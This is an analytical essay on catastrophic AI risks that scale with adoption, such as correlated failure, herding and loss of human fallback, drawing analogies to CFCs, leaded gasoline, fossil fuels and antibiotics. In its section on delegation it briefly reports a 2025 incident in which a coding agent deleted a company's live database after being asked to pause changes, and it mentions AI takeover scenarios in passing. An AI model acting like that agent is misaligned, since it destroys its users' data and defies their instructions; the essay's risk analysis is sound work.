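# Catastrophic AI risks that grow with adoption rather than with frontier capability

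## Frontier capability, adoption, and the risks usually assigned to each

Some of the dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to society depend on how capable the most advanced system is, while others depend on how many people and organizations use AI, how much they leave to it, and how similar their systems are. Writers on AI risk mostly associate catastrophe with the most advanced systems and treat the harms of wide use as serious but survivable. This division is convenient but may be wrong, because an unremarkable model that nearly everyone relies on might also do damage on the scale of a whole society.

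### The basic terms

The capability frontier is what the most capable AI systems can do, whether or not they are widely used. A company that trains a stronger model and keeps it in-house moves the frontier without changing any workplace but its own. Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or agency to use AI, and the level of adoption is the share of potential users who use it or the share of tasks they use it for. Diffusion is the social process through which that level rises. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguished adoption from diffusion in this way in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

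The number of people who use AI doesn't show the depth of delegation, meaning how much of a task or decision they leave to AI without a human check. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors reported using AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that this figure includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who has AI type up her notes and a doctor who lets it choose the treatment would both count as adopters, though the risks to their patients are very different.

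A catastrophe harms at least a whole society, such as a country, and is very hard or impossible to reverse. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case, which permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Examples are human extinction and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

Systemic risk is defined by its mechanism rather than its size. It is the risk that a whole system, such as a financial market, stops working because of how its parts are connected or alike. A banking panic that freezes payments for a week is a systemic failure, but it is not a catastrophe if the banks reopen. A virus that one person engineers and releases could be a catastrophe without a systemic failure causing it. AI policy writing often uses "systemic" more loosely, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, for any large social harm that goes beyond the effects of one AI system.

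### From invention to diffusion

Their essay treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and describes the stages by which such a technology comes to matter. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce their own). Innovation turns those methods into products that people and businesses can use. Diffusion comes last, and may require firms to reorganize and laws and habits to change. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the sequence with software: first the language model, then a code editor that runs on it, then simple apps that individuals make with the editor, and eventually a world of extremely personalized software.

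Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Where mistakes could do serious harm, safety concerns slow adoption. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on physicians' own diagnoses. Elsewhere, the limit is how quickly organizations can change. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once factory owners redesigned the whole plant around the production line.

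The same gap between having a technology and using it appears in the early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Their guide adds that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight and most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after "thinking" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

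A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects to the choice of comparisons, arguing that AI looks more like social media, search and the smartphone, which took years to spread, than like electricity, which took decades. It also points out that a survey of adults leaves out use through business software and probably misses the heaviest individual users. These are fair objections to the estimate of speed, but they don't undermine the division into stages, which matters most here because it separates what AI can do from what people do with it.

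### Which harms Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic

Narayanan and Kapoor examine accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI acting against the intent of its developer or user) as risks that could be catastrophic or existential. They place a long list of other harms "below this level", including massive job losses in specific occupations, growing inequality, concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, these harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones, because they arise when people and organizations use AI to pursue their own interests and AI amplifies instabilities that a society already has. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and political upheaval.

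The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable AI, from accumulative ones, in which smaller AI-driven threats and the erosion of political and economic structures add up. Narayanan and Kapoor say her accumulative risks roughly match their own list, but they think such risks are unlikely to be existential. Her account also emphasizes hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism".

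The main thing missing from the essay is an argument for that ceiling. "Unlikely to be existential" is a weaker claim than "below catastrophic", and the Industrial Revolution is a single case, which societies survived under conditions that may not recur. Some of the listed risks, such as AI that enables authoritarian rule, would be catastrophes under the definition above if they went far enough and lasted. The essay's discussion of accidents even includes a catastrophe that comes from wide use. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if an AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehavior could cause catastrophically widespread data loss. They treat this as a problem of concentrated power and propose decentralization and resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

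### Two arguments that can come apart

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up to the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) state that they make two arguments. The essay can naturally be read as making only one, that there is little to fear because AI spreads slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's labor-market argument rests on slow diffusion. Before a new capability affects jobs, somebody has to build a product with it, firms have to change how they work, and everyone involved has to meet regulatory requirements. They therefore doubt the forecast by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that white-collar employment will soon collapse. A chart of the labor debate from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient", who expect displacement over decades, and Amodei among "the alarmed".

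The argument about misuse rests on the balance between offense and defense, which depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more and whether society prepares. It can't rest on slow diffusion, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. On misalignment, the guide makes a separate argument, that people can keep AI under control even if nobody solves the problem of giving it the right goals. Since the economic and safety arguments barely overlap, a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

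Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts the labor argument but is much gloomier about safety. On labor, he cites average economic growth, unemployment below five percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. On safety, he points to cyberattacks and biological risks. He holds that AI is abnormal because it brings emergent dangers that even its developers do not know about, and that these would justify restricting what companies may release.

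### The two-track view

Thompson's combination is close to an assumption that runs through much of the debate, and "the two-track view" is a convenient name for it. It joins two claims:

1. The frontier claim is that the pace of the capability frontier governs catastrophic risk.
2. The diffusion claim is that the pace of diffusion governs everyday harm, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and bad information, and that this harm stays below the catastrophic level however far AI spreads.

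The last clause is the most important part, though it is easy to overlook. Hardly anyone would deny that more use means more everyday harm, but it is still unclear whether enough everyday harm can turn into something worse.

The two-track view would be correct if all AI risks resembled one of two examples. In the first, one malicious person has a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The harm that person can do doesn't depend on how many other people use the model. In the second, a hiring program wrongly rejects two in every hundred qualified applicants, which means ten people if 500 apply and 100,000 if five million do. The harm to those people is grave, but it grows in proportion to use, and there is no obvious point at which it changes in kind.

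Nobody prominent seems to hold this view in pure form. Thompson comes closest, though his reported view of jobs is about the evidence so far, not what wider use could eventually do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also comes close. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, and it names biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk, one that requires only that AI lower the technical skill an attacker needs. But it also doubts that many jobs will survive in the long run and expects a disaster for the developing world even in the best case, which is hard to reconcile with the diffusion claim.

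Narayanan and Kapoor accept a ceiling like the one in the diffusion claim but reject the frontier claim outright. They argue that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts.

Each half of the two-track view appears most often in policy writing, usually without the other. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reserves preemptive risk regulation for the most sophisticated systems, citing their potential for autonomous operation, deception and help with biological weapons, and notes that many foreseeable misuses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* also ties existential risk to highly capable systems. A review of the normal-technology essay on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, groups labor displacement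 with deepfakes and misinformation as "here-and-now harms". The agenda for the 2023 British AI summit listed unexpected capabilities at the frontier and societal diffusion separately, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. None of these sources states the two-track view as a doctrine. It appears mostly in how institutions divide up their work, which may be why few people have had to defend it.

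### The position in December 2026

Frontier capability and adoption have both increased greatly since the essay appeared in April 2025. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) was skeptical of a Google demonstration but acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can keep making progress for very long periods. Near-frontier capability is also easy to obtain. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far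 Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. More than a billion people use AI. A count of firms would be less informative, because it would treat a company where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one where agents do most of the programming. Anthropic is among the heavy users. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest, but it is plainly no longer modest at a firm like Anthropic.

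### Where the view comes under strain

A commentary from the publisher O'Reilly agrees with much of the normal-technology essay but criticizes it for only touching on "risks of scale", the dangers of doing things at previously impossible volumes and speeds. Four such risks cast doubt on the two-track view. One is correlated failure, in which many systems fail at the same time or on the same cases because they rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. Another is herding in finance, in which AI systems respond to the same signals in the same way and markets move sharply together. A third is labor displacement, which could happen faster than workers and governments can adjust. The slowest of the four is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work through which they have exercised it.

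## What it means for a risk to grow with adoption

A risk grows with adoption when wide use could make it catastrophic even if AI never got any better. This definition is more useful than one that covers every harm that increases with use. Almost every harm from AI does, because a system that nobody uses rarely hurts anyone, so the broader definition would group correlated failure and gradual disempowerment with spam.

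### Risk as a function of capability and adoption

Analysts usually measure a risk by combining how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for monitoring AI risk over time, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period. This is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. The same AI model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks in themselves.

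Let C be the capability frontier, A the level of adoption, and R(C, A) the expected harm from one risk over a fixed period. Each risk needs its own function. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses one function for an AI that pursues the wrong goals and another for a person who misuses AI, because misuse requires a capable system but not one that acts on its own.

A risk grows with adoption if R rises steeply with A at a fixed C. "Steeply" means that going from light use to a level that a society could plausibly reach is enough to turn a harm the society can absorb into a catastrophe. The curve between those two levels can have any shape. A certain loss of a million dollars and a one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion have the same expected value, so it's worth tracking the chance of a catastrophe separately from expected harm.

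In practice C and A tend to rise together. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, expect wider deployment as AI systems become more capable. Progress at the frontier therefore affects risk by two routes:

dR/dC = ∂R/∂C + (∂R/∂A) × (dA/dC)

Here ∂R/∂C is the change in risk as AI improves but use stays the same. The rest of the change comes from the extra use that better AI attracts. Anyone who watches AI improve and risk increase sees only the total, and may attribute harm that comes through adoption to frontier capability.

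### The hold-one-fixed test

The hold-one-fixed test is a thought experiment for telling these routes apart. It has four steps:

1. Describe the harm concretely, including its mechanism and how bad it would have to be to count as a catastrophe.
2. Stop the frontier at today's level and let use spread for, say, twenty years. Ask whether the harm becomes catastrophic.
3. Return to today, hold use where it is, and let the frontier advance for twenty years. Ask the same question.
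4. Let both advance, in case the harm needs both.

Traffic congestion is an example of a problem that grows with adoption. Cities would still have traffic jams if car design had frozen decades ago while the number of cars kept growing, and better engines would hardly have changed congestion if the number of cars had stayed the same. The danger of driving too fast on an empty road, by contrast, depends on the car and the driver, not on how many other people own cars.

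With AI, it is less obvious what to hold fixed. The capability frontier covers complete systems, so stopping work on new models would not be enough to keep it from advancing. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, an agent that Google DeepMind built by connecting a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It became the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it. In step 2, nobody may build a system that can do something no earlier system could, but an accounting firm may still connect an existing model to its invoices. Goemans and colleagues think most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance the frontier, which would leave plenty of room for use to spread.

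In step 3, existing users may switch to newer models as long as they keep the same tasks, permissions and human checks. If they couldn't switch, new models could do harm only inside the companies that built them, and the test would understate the risk from frontier capability.

People delegate more partly because AI gets better, which counts somewhat against step 2, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* suggests that this isn't the only reason. Among the longest sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas one would expect jumps if new capabilities were the only cause. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. Three months of data on one product can't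 show how far delegation would go in twenty years, but they make it doubtful that delegation would stop growing as soon as frontier capability stopped advancing.

### The parts of adoption

Two societies could have the same share of AI users and face very different risks, so A has to combine several quantities. The share of users is the easiest to measure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which nearly nine in ten reported that their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. If that figure is close to right for organizations in general, the share can hardly rise, and most future growth in A will have to come from the other quantities.

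People could still delegate much more deeply to AI than they do now. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI classifier to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about ten actions per instruction, or about 16 in sessions where it also made most of the planning decisions. Expert users got more work out of Claude per instruction than novices did, so deep delegation doesn't necessarily indicate carelessness.

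Delegation also includes what an AI system has permission to access. In July 2025, according to the World Internet Conference, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database even though the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform urgently introduced safeguards, including separating development databases from live ones. This separation reduces the damage an agent can do without making the underlying model less capable.

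Even if every firm delegates the same amount to AI, the risk depends on how many of them use the same model. If a thousand firms use a thousand unrelated models, a flaw in one model affects one firm, but if they all use the same model, a flaw in it affects all of them at once, causing a correlated failure.

When systems are connected, a failure in one can spread to others. Goemans and colleagues mention AI agents in financial markets, where one agent's actions become another's inputs and the effects can escalate. Counting connections would be a misleading way to measure this risk because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a small disruption in a critical service can matter more than a large failure in an isolated component.

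The remaining part is the loss of human fallback, meaning the people, skills and procedures that could take over if AI failed. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how workers who hand complex tasks to machines get out of practice. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, thought catastrophic outcomes were possible if critical national infrastructure or defense systems relied on fragile AI components and had no fallback.

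Unlike the other parts, fallback depends heavily on past adoption. A hospital that adopted AI last month still has staff who remember the old routine, while one that adopted it ten years ago may not, even if both now use AI in the same way. Cutting back on AI would not immediately restore the lost skills, so R could be higher when adoption is falling than it was at the same level of adoption on the way up.

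### Three shapes of growth

The simplest pattern is proportional growth, in which twice as much use does twice as much harm. The hiring program described earlier works this way. *The Missing Variable* (2025) discusses a risk formula by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that does too. For each hazardous event, the formula multiplies probability, severity, exposure and vulnerability, so if exposure doubles and nothing else changes, the risk doubles. The formula gives steeper growth only if another factor rises with exposure, as vulnerability would if AI use eroded the ability to fall back on humans. Proportional growth could still end in catastrophe if the harm per use were large enough, but society would have some warning, because at 1% of the eventual level of use it would already see 1% of the eventual harm.

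Threshold growth gives much less warning. Suppose AI does some share of a country's work and could fail everywhere at once, and that spare human staff could then take over up to 20% of all work. If AI's share is 20% or less, no output is lost in a failure. Above that, the loss is AI's share minus 20 percentage points.

| Share of work done by AI | Output lost with no spare staff | Output lost if spare staff can cover 20% |
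|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% |

This country could double its use of AI from 10% to 20% and go through several failures without losing any output. A failure at 80% would do serious harm, but people might reasonably conclude from the earlier failures that AI failures are harmless. Between 30% and 80%, use rises less than threefold while the loss from a failure rises sixfold.

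The example assumes that the spare staff stay, but employers have an obvious reason to cut people they don't seem to need. If spare capacity had fallen to 5% by the time AI did 30% of the work, the loss would be 25% instead of 10%. The example also simplifies by treating all work as equally important. Real organizations would have different amounts of spare capacity, which would blur the threshold, but the risk can still rise dangerously without a sharp break. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate threshold behavior with a smooth S-shaped curve whose inputs can reinforce one another, though they have not fitted it to data.

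The third shape is faster than proportional growth, and networks can produce it. Among n agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links, or pairs that could interact. Ten agents have 45 possible links and a hundred have 4,950, so ten times as many agents means roughly a hundred times as many possible links. If every link had the same small chance of passing on a fault, the expected number of faults passed on would grow just as fast.

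Most agents will never deal with one another, so a network in which every agent interacts with every other is the most extreme case. If each agent could interact with at most ten others, a thousand agents would have at most 5,000 links, and that maximum would grow only in proportion to the number of agents. How fast the number of links grows therefore depends largely on whether new agents join an open network or work separately.

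### Earlier concepts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a class of risk close to this one. The paper classifies the ways a technology could devastate civilization when states have only a limited ability to police individuals and solve global problems together. In a "Type-2b" vulnerability, a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. Bostrom illustrates this with an imaginary version of global warming in which temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. No single driver could cause this much warming, and it could happen without any driver wanting it.

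Bostrom's main contribution is his account of incentives. Destroying a city takes unusual motives, but money, status and convenience are enough to make millions of people drive. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts more than a decade, which is much higher than harm to a single country. Risks that grow with adoption go beyond his definition in one respect, because early adoption may do no damage. In the spare-staff example, raising AI's share of the work from 10% to 15% causes no loss if the AI fails, but it uses up a quarter of the spare capacity.

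In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also considers how harms interact over time. In the decisive catastrophe she describes, the effects of a superintelligent AI (one that surpasses human intelligence) spread rapidly through nearly every system that society depends on. In the accumulative one, disruptions in particular sectors compound and weaken society's ability to recover, until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario for 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already destabilized by AI, collapse, and distrust caused by years of disinformation prevents a coordinated response.

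She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid global spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since societies recovered from it. Not every accumulative risk grows mainly with adoption. Her scenario includes pervasive everyday use of AI, but also botnets (networks of hijacked devices) that act as agents and AI that helps private laboratories develop deadlier pathogens, so both C and A rise in it.

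In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe question the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argue that both categories draw attention to the last person or system in a chain of causes. Their structural perspective starts from the assumption that, in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would leave the level of risk basically unchanged. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. One of their examples is labor displacement, which requires neither a malfunction nor a malicious actor.

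Structure also helps explain why people can delegate more to AI even when they know the dangers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defense official Bob Work, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. A company whose competitors have removed human checks may face similar pressure.

A risk can be structural without growing with adoption. For example, AI could help a state find another state's nuclear missiles and submarines, and the threatened state might then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Only a handful of governments would need to use such a system for this risk to arise, whether or not the rest of the world used AI.

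### Hard cases

The risk of a single attacker using a model to make a pathogen seems clearly outside the class, but it also appears to rise steeply with A at a fixed C. Suppose one person in a hundred million would carry out such an attack if they could. If a million people have the model, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 1%. If a billion people have it, an attack is almost certain.

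In the pathogen case, though, access has risen rather than adoption. If anyone can download the model, the attacker has it no matter how much everyone else uses it. A should therefore count actual use, and the test should hold access constant while use spreads. The pathogen case then stays outside the class, and it matches what Bostrom calls a "Type-1" vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. But the risk that an attacker tampers with a model most hospitals rely on falls inside the class. Even if that attacker works alone, the damage depends on how many hospitals use the model and whether their staff can manage without it.

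Many small harms can grow indefinitely with use and never become a catastrophe. The quickest check is to assume 100% adoption. If every employer used the hiring program and its mistakes were unrelated from one application to the next, it would unfairly reject two in every hundred qualified applications, and most of those applicants could succeed elsewhere. That would be a serious, large-scale injustice, but not irreversible harm to a whole society. Kasirzadeh also grants that not all social risks from AI have existential implications. If the program rejected the same people everywhere, the harm would arise through a different mechanism, and the test would have to be repeated.

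An AI investment bubble is harder to classify because it could do great economic damage and is closely tied to expectations about adoption. Suppose investors borrow heavily to build data centers, expecting revenue that may never arrive. If the frontier stops and use spreads, revenue rises and the bubble becomes less dangerous. If the frontier advances and use stays where it is, investors may become more excited and borrow even more, but they could also do that without any technical progress. The main driver is the amount of money they have staked on future use, which R(C, A) leaves out. A crash could still set off a risk that does grow with adoption. If an AI provider went bankrupt and had to shut down its service, the damage to its customers would depend on how many relied on it and how much of their work they could still do without it.

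## Earlier technologies that became gravely harmful only at mass use

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), leaded gasoline, fossil fuels, antibiotics and a popular type of hybrid corn all did harm that societies could tolerate, or that nobody noticed, until their use became very widespread. None of them had to become more advanced to become dangerous. The CFC in a 1975 refrigerator was much the same as the one in a 1935 refrigerator, and burning a ton of coal releases about as much carbon dioxide now as it did in the 19th century. These five cases are therefore about the closest historical examples of the second step of the hold-one-fixed test, in which capability stops advancing and use spreads.

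### Substances that accumulate

CFCs came onto the market around 1930 as refrigerants that neither burned nor poisoned anyone. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts their share of the refrigerant market at 15% by 1938, and annual sales of CFC-powered aerosol cans at 2.3 billion by 1968. Their great advantage was that they hardly react with anything. For the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

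Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

How much chlorine reaches the stratosphere depends on all past use, not only on this year's. If S is the amount of a CFC in the air, E the amount released each year and τ the average time a molecule survives, then

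dS/dt = E − S/τ

If annual emissions (E) stay constant, the amount of a CFC in the atmosphere (S) rises until it equals E × τ, where τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime. In the early 1970s the atmosphere held roughly five years' worth of CFC production. Even if sales had never grown again, the amount of a CFC that lasts a hundred years would eventually have reached a hundred years' worth, twenty times as much. The risk function R(C, A) has to allow for harm that can keep increasing long after adoption levels off.

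The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, before anyone had observed damage. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The loss was much worse than the gradual thinning chemists had expected, because particles in the cold Antarctic clouds speed up the destruction. Ozone loss therefore had a threshold over Antarctica, where no hole appeared during the first five decades of CFC use, but it grew more smoothly elsewhere.

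Governments responded quickly. *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), a short note by Rowland and Molina on their own research, already reported an international agreement to control CFC emissions. This was the Montreal Protocol, adopted on September 16, 1987, which every country has since ratified. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. Although people usually cite this case as the great success, full recovery is expected to take around eighty years from the treaty.

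The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex and estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

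A NASA-led study from 2009 simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which production of CFCs, used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans, kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, about two thirds of the global ozone layer was gone in the simulation, which would have been a catastrophe.

Leaded gasoline drew an earlier and stronger warning but took far longer to disappear. Tetraethyl lead prevents engine knock, in which fuel burns too early in the cylinder. In December 1922 the US Surgeon General asked the chairman of DuPont whether anyone had considered its effect on public health. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the additive at General Motors and later led the development of CFCs, replied that they had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data.

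*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reports that motorists bought about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline between February 1923, when sales began, and May 1925, when the manufacturer suspended them. By then, workers who made the concentrated additive had begun to die. Lanphear (2024), in a review for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, writes that 80% of those making it for Standard Oil in New Jersey had lead poisoning, and that New Jersey, Philadelphia and New York City banned the fuel.

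At a federal conference that May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson argued that lead builds up in the body and that many painters and typesetters already had about as much as they could tolerate. He warned that a little more from car exhaust would cause a great many new cases of lead poisoning. Robert Kehoe, chief medical officer of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, answered that governments should not ban it until someone had shown that lead from exhaust was toxic.

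Howell's committee of seven experts, appointed by the Surgeon General, had about seven months to settle the matter. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. But its members admitted that they had studied few people for a short time, and that widespread use might create very different conditions. They asked the government to keep investigating. Their warning accurately described a risk that grows with adoption, but it had almost no effect. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, estimates that 90% of American gasoline contained lead between 1930 and 1976. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that worldwide use peaked in the 1970s and 1980s, when virtually all countries added lead to fuel.

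Part of the delay arose because, before the 1940s, scientists could not measure lead in small enough quantities to study its effects on health and the environment (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). In the 1960s, the geochemist Clair Patterson found about a thousand times as much lead in the bones of people in industrialized countries as in preindustrial bones. By then, almost no unexposed population was left for comparison. A postmortem study of 129 Britons, published in 1975, found an average of 165 milligrams of lead in men's bodies. Men with diagnosed lead poisoning had 566 milligrams, only about three times as much.

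The American government first proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline in February 1972. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would publicly support the rule. The catalytic converter, not the health rule, got lead out of new cars' fuel in 1975, because lead ruins the converters, which clean other pollutants from exhaust. A rapid phase-down on health grounds followed in 1986. Average blood lead had already fallen from 150 micrograms per liter in 1976 to 90 in 1980. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

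Estimates of the death toll vary widely, and they cover lead from every source, not just gasoline:

| Year of the estimate's data | Deaths attributed to lead | Where the estimate appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 0.9 million | Global Burden of Disease Study |
| 2019 | 5.5 million, from cardiovascular disease | Lanphear |
| 2023 | 3.5 million, from cardiovascular disease | Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation |

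*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites the lowest of these estimates of deaths from lead exposure. The latest, reported in Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*, is higher than the older figure partly because the researchers included heart damage that lead causes other than through high blood pressure. They think past use of leaded gasoline explains much of the long-term burden. They also found that lead in bone peaked only around 2001, decades after many rich countries began removing it from fuel.

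The estimates of 3.5 million and 5.5 million deaths are too uncertain to rely on, though the true number is probably in the millions. The highest estimate depends on a correlation in which people with average blood lead for a poor or middle-income country are about 50% more likely to die of cardiovascular disease. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that the confidence interval runs from 10% to 90%, and has checked the correlation against quasi-experimental studies. *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension*, a European position paper, argues that an influential American estimate was inflated because it did not account for the steep fall in blood lead while researchers were following their subjects.

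The evidence on children's intelligence is firmer. In a pooled analysis that Lanphear describes, a rise in blood lead from 10 to 300 micrograms per liter was associated with a loss of nine IQ points, six of them over the first 100 micrograms. Because small doses do so much of the damage, total harm depends mainly on how many people are exposed and grows roughly in proportion to that number. Lead gave very little early warning, even though proportional growth should give some. Nobody can tell by looking at a child that she has lost three IQ points, or by looking at a heart attack that lead brought it on ten years early.

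Fossil fuels involve the largest accumulation. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius, which was too high but roughly right. He badly misjudged adoption. He thought a large increase in carbon dioxide would take thousands of years at the rate people then burned coal, and he expected the milder climate to be pleasant. Emissions have since risen about twenty-five-fold, to some 38 billion tons a year.

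Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to 315 in 1958, when continuous measurements began, and to more than 425 now. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each trillion tons of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C. If fossil fuel burning stayed at today's rate, it would add about 0.17 °C per decade. Temperature rises in proportion to total past emissions, but damage probably rises faster, because an extra half degree does more harm when the world is already hot and may push ice sheets past the point where they can recover. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, but emissions are still near their record.

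### Drugs that lose their effect

Antibiotics are different because using them makes them less effective. A drug kills susceptible bacteria, which leaves more room for any resistant ones to multiply. These spread to other patients and can pass their resistance genes to other bacteria. A course of antibiotics may save the person who takes it while making the same drug slightly less useful to everyone else.

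A simple model shows how this depends on the amount of use. Let p be the share of bacteria that are resistant, u the level of antibiotic use, b the advantage that resistance brings per unit of use, and c the cost to a bacterium of carrying it:

dp/dt = (bu − c) × p × (1 − p)

If bu is less than c, resistance dies out. Above that threshold, it spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when most bacteria have it. Some kinds of resistance barely harm the bacterium, so the threshold is close to zero and cutting back on the drug later achieves little. The model leaves out travel, farming, hospital hygiene and much else, but it explains why a drug can work well for years and then fail quickly.

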